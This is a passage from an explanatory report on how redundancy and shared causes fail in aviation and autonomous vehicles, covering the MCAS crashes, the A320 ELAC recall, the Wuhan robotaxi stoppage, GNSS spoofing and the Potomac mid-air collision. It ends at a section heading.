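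On 26 October 2018 the captain's display on a Lion Air MAX showed speed and altitude faults. Mechanics later replaced an angle-of-attack sensor with one that a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had returned with a 21-degree bias (Bellamy, 2019). *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) reports that mechanics made the replacement the day before the crash and that nobody detected the bias.

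On 29 October the aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610. The false reading made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots repeatedly pulled it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the reading from the left-hand sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. MCAS activated again, and the crash killed 157 people. Both a steady bias and a sudden jump to an implausible value led to a crash because MCAS did not compare the faulty reading with the one from the sensor on the other side.

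AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as only a major failure. Boeing based this rating on the assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer and faced repeated activations that Boeing had not tested in a simulator. The rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies only to conditions that engineers have classed as catastrophic.

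After the investigators reported, Boeing said that MCAS would compare both sensors, according to World of Aviation. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is enough here because the software can leave MCAS off when they disagree, and the pilots can fly without it. A driverless car in moving traffic can't simply switch off its perception when its sensors disagree.

### The A320 computer fault

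On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, on its way from Cancún to Newark, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on throughout. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the US accident board's records, puts the altitude loss at about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

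The suspected component was the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which converts commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. An A320 has two ELACs. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

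On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The suspected mechanism is a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. This can happen even when the sensor is working correctly.

Regulators ordered airlines to replace the ELAC or its software before the next passenger flight. The order applied to software version L104, which FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as an update meant to protect against loss of control. Airlines had to go back to the earlier L103+. RNZ (2025) cites industry sources who expected about two-thirds of the affected aircraft to need only the older software. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the fix, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines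 Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. JetBlue had more disruption than most American airlines, with 50 of its 150 affected aircraft still grounded on Sunday afternoon.

Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day, which weakens the solar explanation. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an account from a Belgian space-weather centre, describes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as more plausible. It also reports that Airbus reached its conclusion by testing other explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling them out. Ruling out other explanations is reasonable grounds for a precaution, but it's weaker evidence than a trace of the corrupted data would be.

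SIDC also contrasts the case with Qantas 72, where it says investigators judged a particle strike extremely unlikely. That overstates the Australian finding, which left the question open.

Particles strike aircraft computers all the time, so a strike, if there was one, does not by itself explain why the controls were affected. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Several channels perform the same calculation and a voter picks the majority result. Software may also keep three copies of critical data, so that it can restore a damaged copy from the others. Daniels, who helped write the main standard for aircraft software, suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough of this protection. He calls this a guess, but it would explain why the trouble appeared so soon after the update and why going back to the older version was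 an acceptable remedy.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the software. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question relied on software that Thales was not responsible for, according to a message reproduced in Daniels's *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025).

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order on 22 July 2026. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install approved later versions as well as L103+. It also required changes to the flight manuals of affected aircraft. In the worst case it describes, the elevator moves violently enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. EASA still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* records that the NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026.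 The NTSB has not announced a probable cause.

A severe solar storm would be a harder test because it would expose every computer on every aircraft in a region at once. On 11 November 2025, less than two weeks after the JetBlue flight, radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to almost ten times its normal level. Researchers at the University of Surrey estimate that memory errors could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte. According to the university's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026), an extreme storm could raise the number of upsets from a few per hour to thousands. Voting handles one damaged channel well, but if upsets become ten times as frequent and each takes as long to clear as before, two channels are a hundred times as likely to be wrong at the same moment.

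### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of three sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, so its chance of failing in any given hour is 10⁻⁴. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².

Now suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as ice. The chance of a shared failure is

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

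This is a million times larger than the first figure, and a thousand times larger than the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. A fourth sensor of the same kind would reduce the independent part to 10⁻¹⁶ but leave the shared part at one in a million. To meet the limit of one in a billion, engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction from 1% to 0.001%. They could hardly confirm this by testing, because they should expect only one shared failure in every 100,000 failures, and it would take a billion sensor-hours to collect that many failures.

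Hidden faults also reduce the benefit of spare sensors. If a backup fails once in 10,000 hours and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time on average. The 10⁻¹² figure assumes that all three sensors are working at the start of each hour.

The natural remedy is to use spares with different manufacturers, power supplies and methods of measurement. For software, this means having separate teams write programs for the same task. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately but using the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test cases.

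Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the test cases, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs even though they had never spoken to each other.

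Voting among three programs would still have helped. A single program failed in about 700 of every million cases on average. Across all possible groups of three, at least two programs failed together in about 37 per million. That is 19 times better, but independent failures would have brought the figure down to about one. Because the experiment used students working on one small problem, it can't show exactly how much shared failures would weaken voting in an airliner's software. It is still a strong reason not to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs to estimate how often they fail together.

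### When a car loses a camera or its lidar

Driverless cars rely less on duplicate sensors than airliners do and more on different kinds of sensor. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting lidar, and radar works in the dark. However, software can't take the middle value of a photograph, a cloud of laser points and a radar return. A neural network usually combines them instead, and it may learn to depend on one of them far more than its designers intended.

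Researchers often test how networks handle sensor failure by deleting or damaging one input and measuring how well the network still finds nearby objects. Many of these tests use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a lidar and five radars. In *MetaBEV* (2023), Ge and colleagues removed the lidar data from BEVFusion, a widely used network that combines cameras and lidar, and from their own network, which they had designed to work with either input missing. Their network scored 35.5 percentage points higher than BEVFusion on the benchmark's combined detection score. With the cameras missing instead, it still scored 69.2%. Losing lidar is much worse for such networks because lidar supplies most of their information about distance.

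Training can reduce this dependence, for example by hiding a sensor's data at random so that the network learns to manage without it. *UniBEV* (Wang et al., 2024) used this method and averaged the results on nuScenes for cameras alone, lidar alone and both together. Its network reached an average precision of 52.5%, compared with 43.5% for BEVFusion. Average precision is higher when a network finds more objects and lower when it makes false detections.

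More recent designs select which sensors to use for each object. *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park et al., 2025) trains three decoders: one for camera data, one for lidar data and one for both. A router sends each possible object to the decoder that suits the quality of the data there. If dirt covers the left-hand camera, the network can rely on lidar on that side and use both sensors elsewhere. The design outperformed earlier networks in tests with dropped cameras, missing lidar beams and a narrowed field of view.

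Paek and Kong added radar in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025). They converted data from all three sensors into a common form so that the network could combine whichever were available. On K-Radar, a Korean dataset that includes a lot of bad weather, the network located objects in three dimensions with an average precision of 73.6%, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier method. That score covers the whole test set, so it does not show how much accuracy the network loses when a particular sensor fails.

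More troublingly, models that interpret images with language can give plausible answers without a usable image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie and colleagues asked 12 of these models about driving scenes, using 19,200 images and about 20,500 questions, and repeated the questions with damaged images and with no image. The models often still answered plausibly, apparently using general knowledge and hints in the wording of the questions. If a model loses little accuracy when its images are damaged, it may have been making little use of the camera to begin with, so its confident answers are poor evidence that the camera works.

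Most of these tests remove data cleanly or damage it in ways the researchers chose beforehand, so they are more informative about missing or obviously corrupted data than about a lidar whose mounting has shifted by half a degree. At 100 metres, that shift makes every object appear nearly 90 centimetres to the side of its true position, which may be enough to put a parked car in the wrong lane.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

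Tesla relies on cameras for its automated driving and began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together. Supporters of Tesla's approach point out that people drive by sight and that roads, signs and signals suit human eyes. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them on millions of cars and collect far more examples of unusual events.

In August 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree with the cameras. This is a real difficulty, as the Qantas aircraft acted on data from a bad sensor unit even though it had two good ones. Every extra sensor also needs calibration and can develop faults of its own.

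But removing a sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the error. If a camera misses a pale lorry against a bright sky and lidar detects it, the conflict is a warning, and the car can slow down while the software resolves it. With cameras alone, the car may have no sign that anything is wrong. Extra cameras help if one breaks or gets dirty, but glare, darkness and fog affect all those facing the same way. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

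The argument for using different kinds of sensor is stronger for rare failures, provided that the software has learned to cope when the sensors disagree. Camera-only cars could still be at least as safe overall as human drivers, who also have trouble with low sun and fog. Comparing Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates would not establish whether lidar improves safety, because the companies also differ in their maps, software and operating areas. A fairer test would run the same driving software over the same roads with and without lidar, after training each version for its own sensors.

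## What happens when a vehicle or aircraft loses its link or its satellite position?

A car whose sensors all work can still stop if it needs an answer from a remote computer or person and can't get one. Wrong satellite signals can make an airliner lose track of its position, even if its three airspeed probes are working. The harm depends on how the link or signal fails and what the vehicle or aircraft was using it for.

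### Four ways for a link to fail

A message can arrive late, go missing, or arrive on time with the wrong content. In a full outage, no messages arrive at all.

| | Advice from a remote assistant | Map and traffic updates | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Harmless to a stopped car, unless the scene changes | Usually harmless for a few minutes | The operator steers by an old picture |
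| Lost messages | The software has to ask again | A new road closure may be missing | The vehicle misses some commands |
| Full outage | The car must decide alone or wait | The stored map slowly goes out of date | The vehicle needs its own autopilot at once |
| False data | The car may act on a wrong answer | The car may plan a route into a closed road | The vehicle may carry out a harmful command |

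Waymo's typical delay of 150 milliseconds each way makes no difference when a stopped car is waiting for advice about cones. But someone steering a car at 30 mph over the same connection would see a picture 150 milliseconds old, and their commands would take another 150 milliseconds to arrive. The car would travel four metres during the combined delay.

Computers usually resend a lost message, so it arrives late. Voice radio doesn't resend anything, so the words are lost unless somebody notices the gap and asks for them again. Words were lost this way when a call was blocked before the collision over Washington in January 2025.

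Software detects a full outage with a heartbeat, a short message that the other end sends at regular intervals. If several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the software treats the link as lost. Setting this number too low causes false alarms. Suppose a server sends each car ten heartbeats a second and 1% go missing at random. A car that treats the link as lost after three misses in a row will raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours, or about 36 an hour across a fleet of 1,000 cars. Waiting for five misses takes only a fifth of a second longer and cuts this to about one every 12 days for the whole fleet. Real losses come in bursts, for example in tunnels, so engineers have to allow more time than this, even though the car relies on old information while it waits.

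A heartbeat signal can confirm that a link is working, and a digital signature can confirm who sent a message, but neither shows that the message is correct. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. Neither check would have caught the error, because the assistant was genuine and the link delivered the answer.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), but the trouble probably started at least ten minutes earlier. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* quotes a passenger named Zhou, who got in at about 8:30.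 Her car kept warning her of a problem and stopped on an elevated road a little over ten minutes later.

The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that some of the cars were stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated expressways with their hazard lights flashing. The doors opened, but many passengers did not dare to step out into fast traffic.

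One screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, according to Taipei Times (2026). A passenger named Lu was stuck on the Third Ring Road, an urban expressway, with lorries passing on both sides. His calls to the number on the screen were repeatedly cut off. He got through on another line, waited nearly an hour for a specialist, and then called the police, who reached him with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m. Zhou waited an hour and a half before passing traffic police rescued her, and she still had to pay the full fare. The last passengers were out by the early hours of 1 April.

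Police reported no injuries, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, which retells reporting by WIRED, describes at least three collisions. In one, a driver had too little time to react after the car ahead swerved around a stopped robotaxi. Another driver's dashboard camera recorded at least 16 stationary Apollo Go cars over 90 minutes.

### What caused it?

In an initial assessment, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026). The term could describe almost anything from a crashed server to a bad software update.

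The explanation that the network failed comes mostly from Apollo Go's customer service. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) pressed the emergency button, got through within seconds and was told there was a network fault. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that, after about half an hour, an automated message in Lu's car also gave a "network issue" as the cause. However, a different customer service agent told City News Service that they knew of no wider malfunction.

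Unnamed industry insiders told Chinese media that the cars had probably run into something unexpected, which triggered a safety self-check. A lost network connection could have triggered that check. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped as a precaution, but names no source.

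A general failure of Wuhan's mobile networks is unlikely, because people on the affected roads used their phones to call hotlines and the police and to post videos, and Lu's app kept showing his trip as active. The fault could have been in Baidu's servers, the cars' own mobile connection, or software that all the cars shared.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish an investigation's findings. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which uses Bloomberg reporting. FintecDaily found nothing further from Baidu in early September. A lost connection to Baidu's servers is the most likely explanation, but no official finding has confirmed it.

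The initial fault, whatever it was, doesn't fully explain the danger. A car that loses its link while its cameras and lidar still work should be able to reach the side of the road. Zhu makes this point too, and a draft Chinese standard would require cars to manage without remote help. Stopping in the fast lane of an expressway was either what the software was designed to do or the most it could still do, and these two problems would need different remedies.

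### The pause in permits

Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. At a meeting that month, the Chinese authorities told local governments to inspect their own automated-driving programmes and tighten safety oversight. They also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, another Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the permit suspension. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

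The industry-wide review ended in late June, and by late July some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. 王 (2026) reports in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that by late June Baidu's existing services were running normally again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing or Hefei.

Service in Wuhan took longer to return. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the roads from early July, some with safety drivers, and by 3 August people could book rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily describes a cautious restart in the outskirts, where users in one district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that in November, local authorities said Baidu was testing on the roads of one district to prepare for a phased return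 of its commercial pilot. By then, the one-evening fault had disrupted the Wuhan service for about eight months.

Baidu also changed its terms for Apollo Go. Since 18 August, the risk notice has listed network faults, interrupted communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride.

### Why the cars stopped together

Ordinary taxis break down one at a time because their drivers and engines are largely independent. Driverless taxis are more exposed to common-cause failures because they may all depend on the same server, login system, mobile operator, map and software version. Feng, a software founder, argues in *When AI Gets the Power to Gridlock a City* that the Wuhan cars must have shared some such dependency, and the argument is strong. Feng also suspects that Baidu's cars rely on the cloud for too much of their driving, but this is a guess,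 and Feng acknowledges that a faulty update, failed mobile masts or a safety rule triggered across the fleet could also have stopped them all.

Smaller outages had happened before. According to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in a few weeks in 2022. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June, and the outages left cars unable to move for long periods. Waymo's cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, though for a different reason.

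A shared failure can also overwhelm the people who handle it. Waymo has about 43 cars per remote assistant, so if every car asked for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. Apollo Go's hotline had the same problem on the night of the stoppage, when many passengers called at once.

### A thousand cars, separately and together

Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops in the road once in 1,000 days on average. If the stops are independent, the fleet averages about one a day, and the chance of 100 or more on the same day is less than one in 10¹⁵⁸. If one shared server causes all the stops instead, all 1,000 cars stop at once, on average once every 1,000 days. Each car still averages one stop per 1,000 days, so the number of stops per mile would be the same for both fleets.

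The difference lies in how harm grows with the number of cars. Suppose ten recovery crews each need half an hour per car. They can easily handle one stop a day, but would need 50 hours to clear 1,000 cars. Stopped cars also block the crews, the buses and each other. As a rough model, let the harm on a given day be K², where K is the number of cars that stop, so that ten cars stopping together do a hundred times as much harm as one. The average of K² is its variance plus the square of its mean:

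- independent stops: 1 + 1² = 2 units per day;
- one shared cause: 999 + 1² = 1,000 units per day.

The shared cause does 500 times as much harm as independent failures at the same average rate. This figure assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of cars stopped at once, and the harm would be smaller on an empty road at night. But independent failures will do less harm than a shared cause in any model where stopped cars make each other's effects worse.

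Engineers can reduce the harm by dividing the fleet. If ten groups of 100 cars each have their own server, and the servers fail independently, the average falls from 1,000 units to about 101. The servers do not fail independently if they all receive the same faulty update at the same time.

Shared failures are also much harder to rule out by driving. By the 3/N rule, a fleet needs 3,000 car-days without a stop to show with 95% confidence that independent stops occur no more than once per 1,000 car-days. A thousand cars can do that in three days. But a day with 1,000 cars on the road provides only one day of evidence about a server they all share. Showing that the server fails no more than once in 1,000 days would take 3,000 days without a failure, or more than eight years. Baidu's hundreds of millions of kilometres were therefore much weaker evidence about this risk than about ordinary crashes.

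### When a drone loses its command link

A drone can't pull over, so its operator has to decide before take-off what it will do without a link. The details vary, but for a large drone that shares airspace with other aircraft, the usual sequence is as follows:

1. The autopilot stops receiving messages from the ground. After a set time, it treats the link as lost.
2. The transponder switches to code 7400, which tells controllers in the United States that the drone's pilot has lost the link.
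3. The drone continues on its current route or circles for a set time, in case the link returns. It may climb, because hills and buildings often block radio signals at low altitude.
4. If the link is still down, the drone flies a stored route to a holding point, away from busy airspace and built-up areas.
5. If the link does not return before fuel runs low, the drone lands by itself at a chosen site. If it can't land safely, it ends the flight where a crash should do the least harm.

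Small consumer drones follow a simpler procedure when they lose their link. They typically hover, climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off, and land. Few carry a transponder, and air traffic controllers usually don't know they are there.

When a large drone loses its link, the controller has to assume that it won't follow instructions or move out of the way of other aircraft. The remote pilot can still telephone the controller and explain the drone's stored plan, but can't change it, so the controller clears other aircraft from the planned route and holding point. The link may come back at any moment, so the controller and pilot need to agree on what the drone does next before it turns.

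The stored plan for a lost link works only if it is up to date. If a controller moves a drone from 12,000 feet to 15,000 and the pilot does not update the plan, the drone may descend to 12,000 feet when the link fails, passing through traffic the controller believed was safely below it.

The stored procedure for a lost link can also fail to run. In August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight from a base in Maryland. The designers had planned for link loss as an ordinary event, but a hidden software fault kept the helicopter from following its procedure. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control about half an hour later.

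Jamming can cut off a drone's link and its satellite positioning at the same time. This is worse than losing the link alone, because a drone can't follow a stored route home if it can't determine its position. A large drone can navigate with motion sensors for a while, but a small one may drift with the wind or land wherever it is.

### Newark's radar and radio outages

Air traffic controllers can lose their connection too. In the spring of 2025, controllers handling flights approaching and leaving Newark, a major airport near New York City, repeatedly lost radar, radio or both.

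| Date in 2025 | What failed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Radar and radio | About 90 seconds for radar; about 30 for radio |
| 9 May, 3:55 a.m. | Radar and radio | About 90 seconds |
| 11 May | The main data line, but the backup worked | The FAA held flights for about 45 minutes |
| 19 May | Radio | About two seconds |

The FAA had moved these controllers from Long Island to Philadelphia in July 2024 to ease a staff shortage, but the system that processed their radar data stayed in New York and sent it to them over telecommunications lines. On 28 April the main line failed and the backup did not take over, according to Sean Duffy, the US transport secretary.

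An aircraft flying at 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, covers more than six nautical miles in 90 seconds. Controllers near airports often keep aircraft only three miles apart. The outages caused no collision, partly because pilots continue on their last instructions, can try other frequencies, and still have TCAS. TCAS uses transponder signals sent directly between aircraft, so a broken line in New Jersey doesn't affect it.

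The disruption lasted far longer than the outages. Several controllers took leave for trauma after 28 April, which worsened the staff shortage, and airlines cancelled or delayed hundreds of flights. The FAA capped Newark at 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during runway works, and at 34 of each afterwards. It also replaced copper lines with fibre and reported in July that the new connection was in use.

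The backup worked on 11 May, as it should have two weeks earlier, but the FAA still stopped traffic because it wasn't sure the backup would hold. That was sensible, because the backup had failed the last time it was needed, and controllers shouldn't depend on it until it has proved reliable.

### How a false position spreads through an aircraft

Satellite navigation works by timing. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal, and the receiver works out its distance from how long the signal took to arrive. Because the receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, it has to solve for four unknowns, three for position and one for time:

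measured distanceᵢ = true distance to satelliteᵢ + c × clock error

Here c is the speed of light, so a timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and the time together, so interference can corrupt both.

GNSS interference includes jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and the receiver usually reports that it has no position. Spoofing imitates the signals, and the receiver may report a false position as valid. This makes spoofing harder to handle, just as believable sensor faults are harder to handle than obvious ones.

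A false position first appears on the navigation display. If the flight computer accepts it, the autopilot may turn the aircraft to correct an error that does not exist. The crew of a business jet bound for Dubai told OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, that in September 2023 the jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission after its navigation went wrong. On some aircraft, the satellite position also feeds into the inertial system, which tracks movement from motion sensors and should serve as the backup. The bad data can then remain after the aircraft leaves the affected area.

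Problems with satellite signals can also disrupt an aircraft's clocks. In 2024, Ken Munro, a British security researcher, described an airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years. The aircraft could no longer use its encrypted communications, probably because such systems check the date before they accept a connection. Engineers needed weeks to reset its systems.

Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If the position is false, the system may issue a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising safely at 35,000 feet, sometimes long after the interference has ended. An unnecessary climb is hazardous, but the larger danger is probably that crews start ignoring the warnings or switch them off. These systems have kept many working aircraft from hitting mountains, and a crew that has heard several false warnings may be slow to respond when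 the terrain is real.

ADS-B then passes the error to controllers and other aircraft, because it broadcasts whatever position the receiver supplies. During jamming, the broadcast may contain no position or mark it as poor, while spoofing may make it show the aircraft many miles from where it is. Controllers with radar can see the mismatch, since radar measures position independently, but over oceans and in remote regions they mostly depend on the positions aircraft report. TCAS is much less exposed because it measures distance from the timing of transponder replies and takes altitude from air pressure. ACAS X does use ADS-B, but checks it against transponder replies.

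Driverless cars depend less on satellites for position, because they can match lidar readings to a stored map. They may still use satellite time to synchronise their sensors, and mobile networks use it to coordinate their masts. Backup clocks in the masts can usually keep time for hours, but a long regional loss of satellite signals could affect the cars' positioning and their data links.

### How often it happens, and what crews fall back on

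EASA and IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported in June 2025 that losses of satellite signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in 2025 up to 28 August. Sweden and five of its neighbours told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025. OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing alone affected about 300 flights a day worldwide in January 2024 and about 1,500 by August that year.

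These figures can't be added together, because some count reports that pilots filed and others count flights through an affected area, many of whose crews would have reported nothing. Every count that covers more than one period rises steeply, though greater awareness may explain part of the rise in reports. Interference near the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean is now too common to call rare. The rare event is an accident in which interference combines with another problem, such as bad weather, a tired crew or an ignored warning.

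Adding receivers for other satellite systems helps if one system breaks down, but it does less against jamming because the systems use neighbouring frequencies. More useful backups do not rely on satellites. An inertial system needs no outside signal, though its error can grow by up to about two nautical miles per hour. Ground beacons let an aircraft calculate its position from distances or bearings, and an instrument landing system guides it to the runway by radio. The FAA has kept a reduced network of older beacons so that an aircraft over most of the mainland United States can find a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles during a satellite outage. A controller with radar can also tell a crew which heading to fly.

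Small airports are especially vulnerable because many have replaced their beacons with satellite approaches, which cost less. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu, Estonia, turned back to Helsinki on consecutive days because interference prevented them from using the airport's satellite approach. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport set up an approach that uses ground beacons.

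## How do small errors combine into a mid-air collision?

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The weather was clear, both aircraft were airworthy, and the pilots and controllers were qualified. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes a series of fairly ordinary errors on a helicopter route with almost no safety margin.

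### The last two minutes

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, was approaching from the south to land on runway 1. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, to make room for departures. The jet therefore had to turn out to the east and then back across the river, over the route the helicopter was following south. The helicopter's crew wore night-vision goggles for a check of the pilot's skills, and an instructor handled the radio.

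| Time before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about a jet circling to runway 33, but the word "circling" is lost in poor reception. The instructor reports the jet in sight. |
| 26 s | A conflict alert starts in the control tower. |
| 20 s | The controller asks whether the helicopter's crew can see the jet. At about the same moment, the jet's TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic". |
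| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots presses a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind". |
| 15 s | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight. |
| 6 s | The instructor asks the pilot to move left. |
| 1 s | The jet's crew reacts to the helicopter and pulls the nose up. |

Each time the instructor reported traffic in sight, he asked for visual separation and the controller approved it. The approval made the helicopter's crew responsible for seeing the jet and keeping clear of it, with no minimum distance. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles or 500 vertical feet apart.

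The NTSB concluded that the instructor never identified the jet. When he first reported it in sight, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark. He probably assumed that it was heading for runway 1, like nearly all traffic from the south. Only 5–7% of such arrivals had used runway 33 in the previous year. The word "circling" might have corrected him. The instruction to "pass behind" would have been a stronger clue, since it makes little sense for a jet that stays well clear of the helicopter's path. His request to move left fits the same mistake, because it would have taken the helicopter away from the runway 1 traffic, but the jet was coming from the left.

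The two crews were also on separate radio frequencies. Both could hear the controller, but neither could hear the other, so the helicopter's crew did not hear the jet's crew accept runway 33. A shared frequency would have let them hear it but would also have been busier, and two people who transmit at once can block each other. Since 1994, the FAA has had a standard for equipment that prevents such blocking, but only one manufacturer has had a design approved under it.

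NTSB chair Homendy describes the controller's workload in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. He was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although there were enough staff to split the job. He felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft, and some minutes later, 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12.

Eyesight was a weak safeguard for both crews. Two aircraft on a collision course hardly move in each other's windows, and peripheral vision mainly picks up movement. In one model that the NTSB cites, for aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds to spot an aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it. The jet and the helicopter were closing at about 200 knots, at night, in front of city lights.

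### Altimeters that were wrong but within limits

The helicopter route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet near the airport, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. The helicopter crew probably believed they were below the limit, because their pressure altimeters were likely reading about 100 feet too low.

Investigators found no fault in the altimeters that would explain this. Air pushed down by the rotor raises the pressure at the sensor, which makes the altimeter read low, and the mountings for external fuel tanks add to the error. The Army tested similar helicopters and estimated an instrument error of 20 to 45 feet, an airflow error of 50 feet with the tank mountings, and a temperature correction of 36 feet for that day. These total 106 to 131 feet, although every part was within its specification. Ground checks don't detect the airflow error because the rotor isn't turning.

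At a true 200 feet, the helicopter would have been 78 feet lower, which may have been enough to miss the jet but would still have been far too close. Over the east bank, a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude was separated vertically by only about 75 feet from a jet on the normal glide path to runway 33. The gap was even smaller farther out over the river, so two crews could follow the published procedures exactly and still have a near mid-air collision.

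Helicopters also often flew too high there. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of 523 flights along the northern part of the route exceeded its altitude limit at some point.

### What the board blamed

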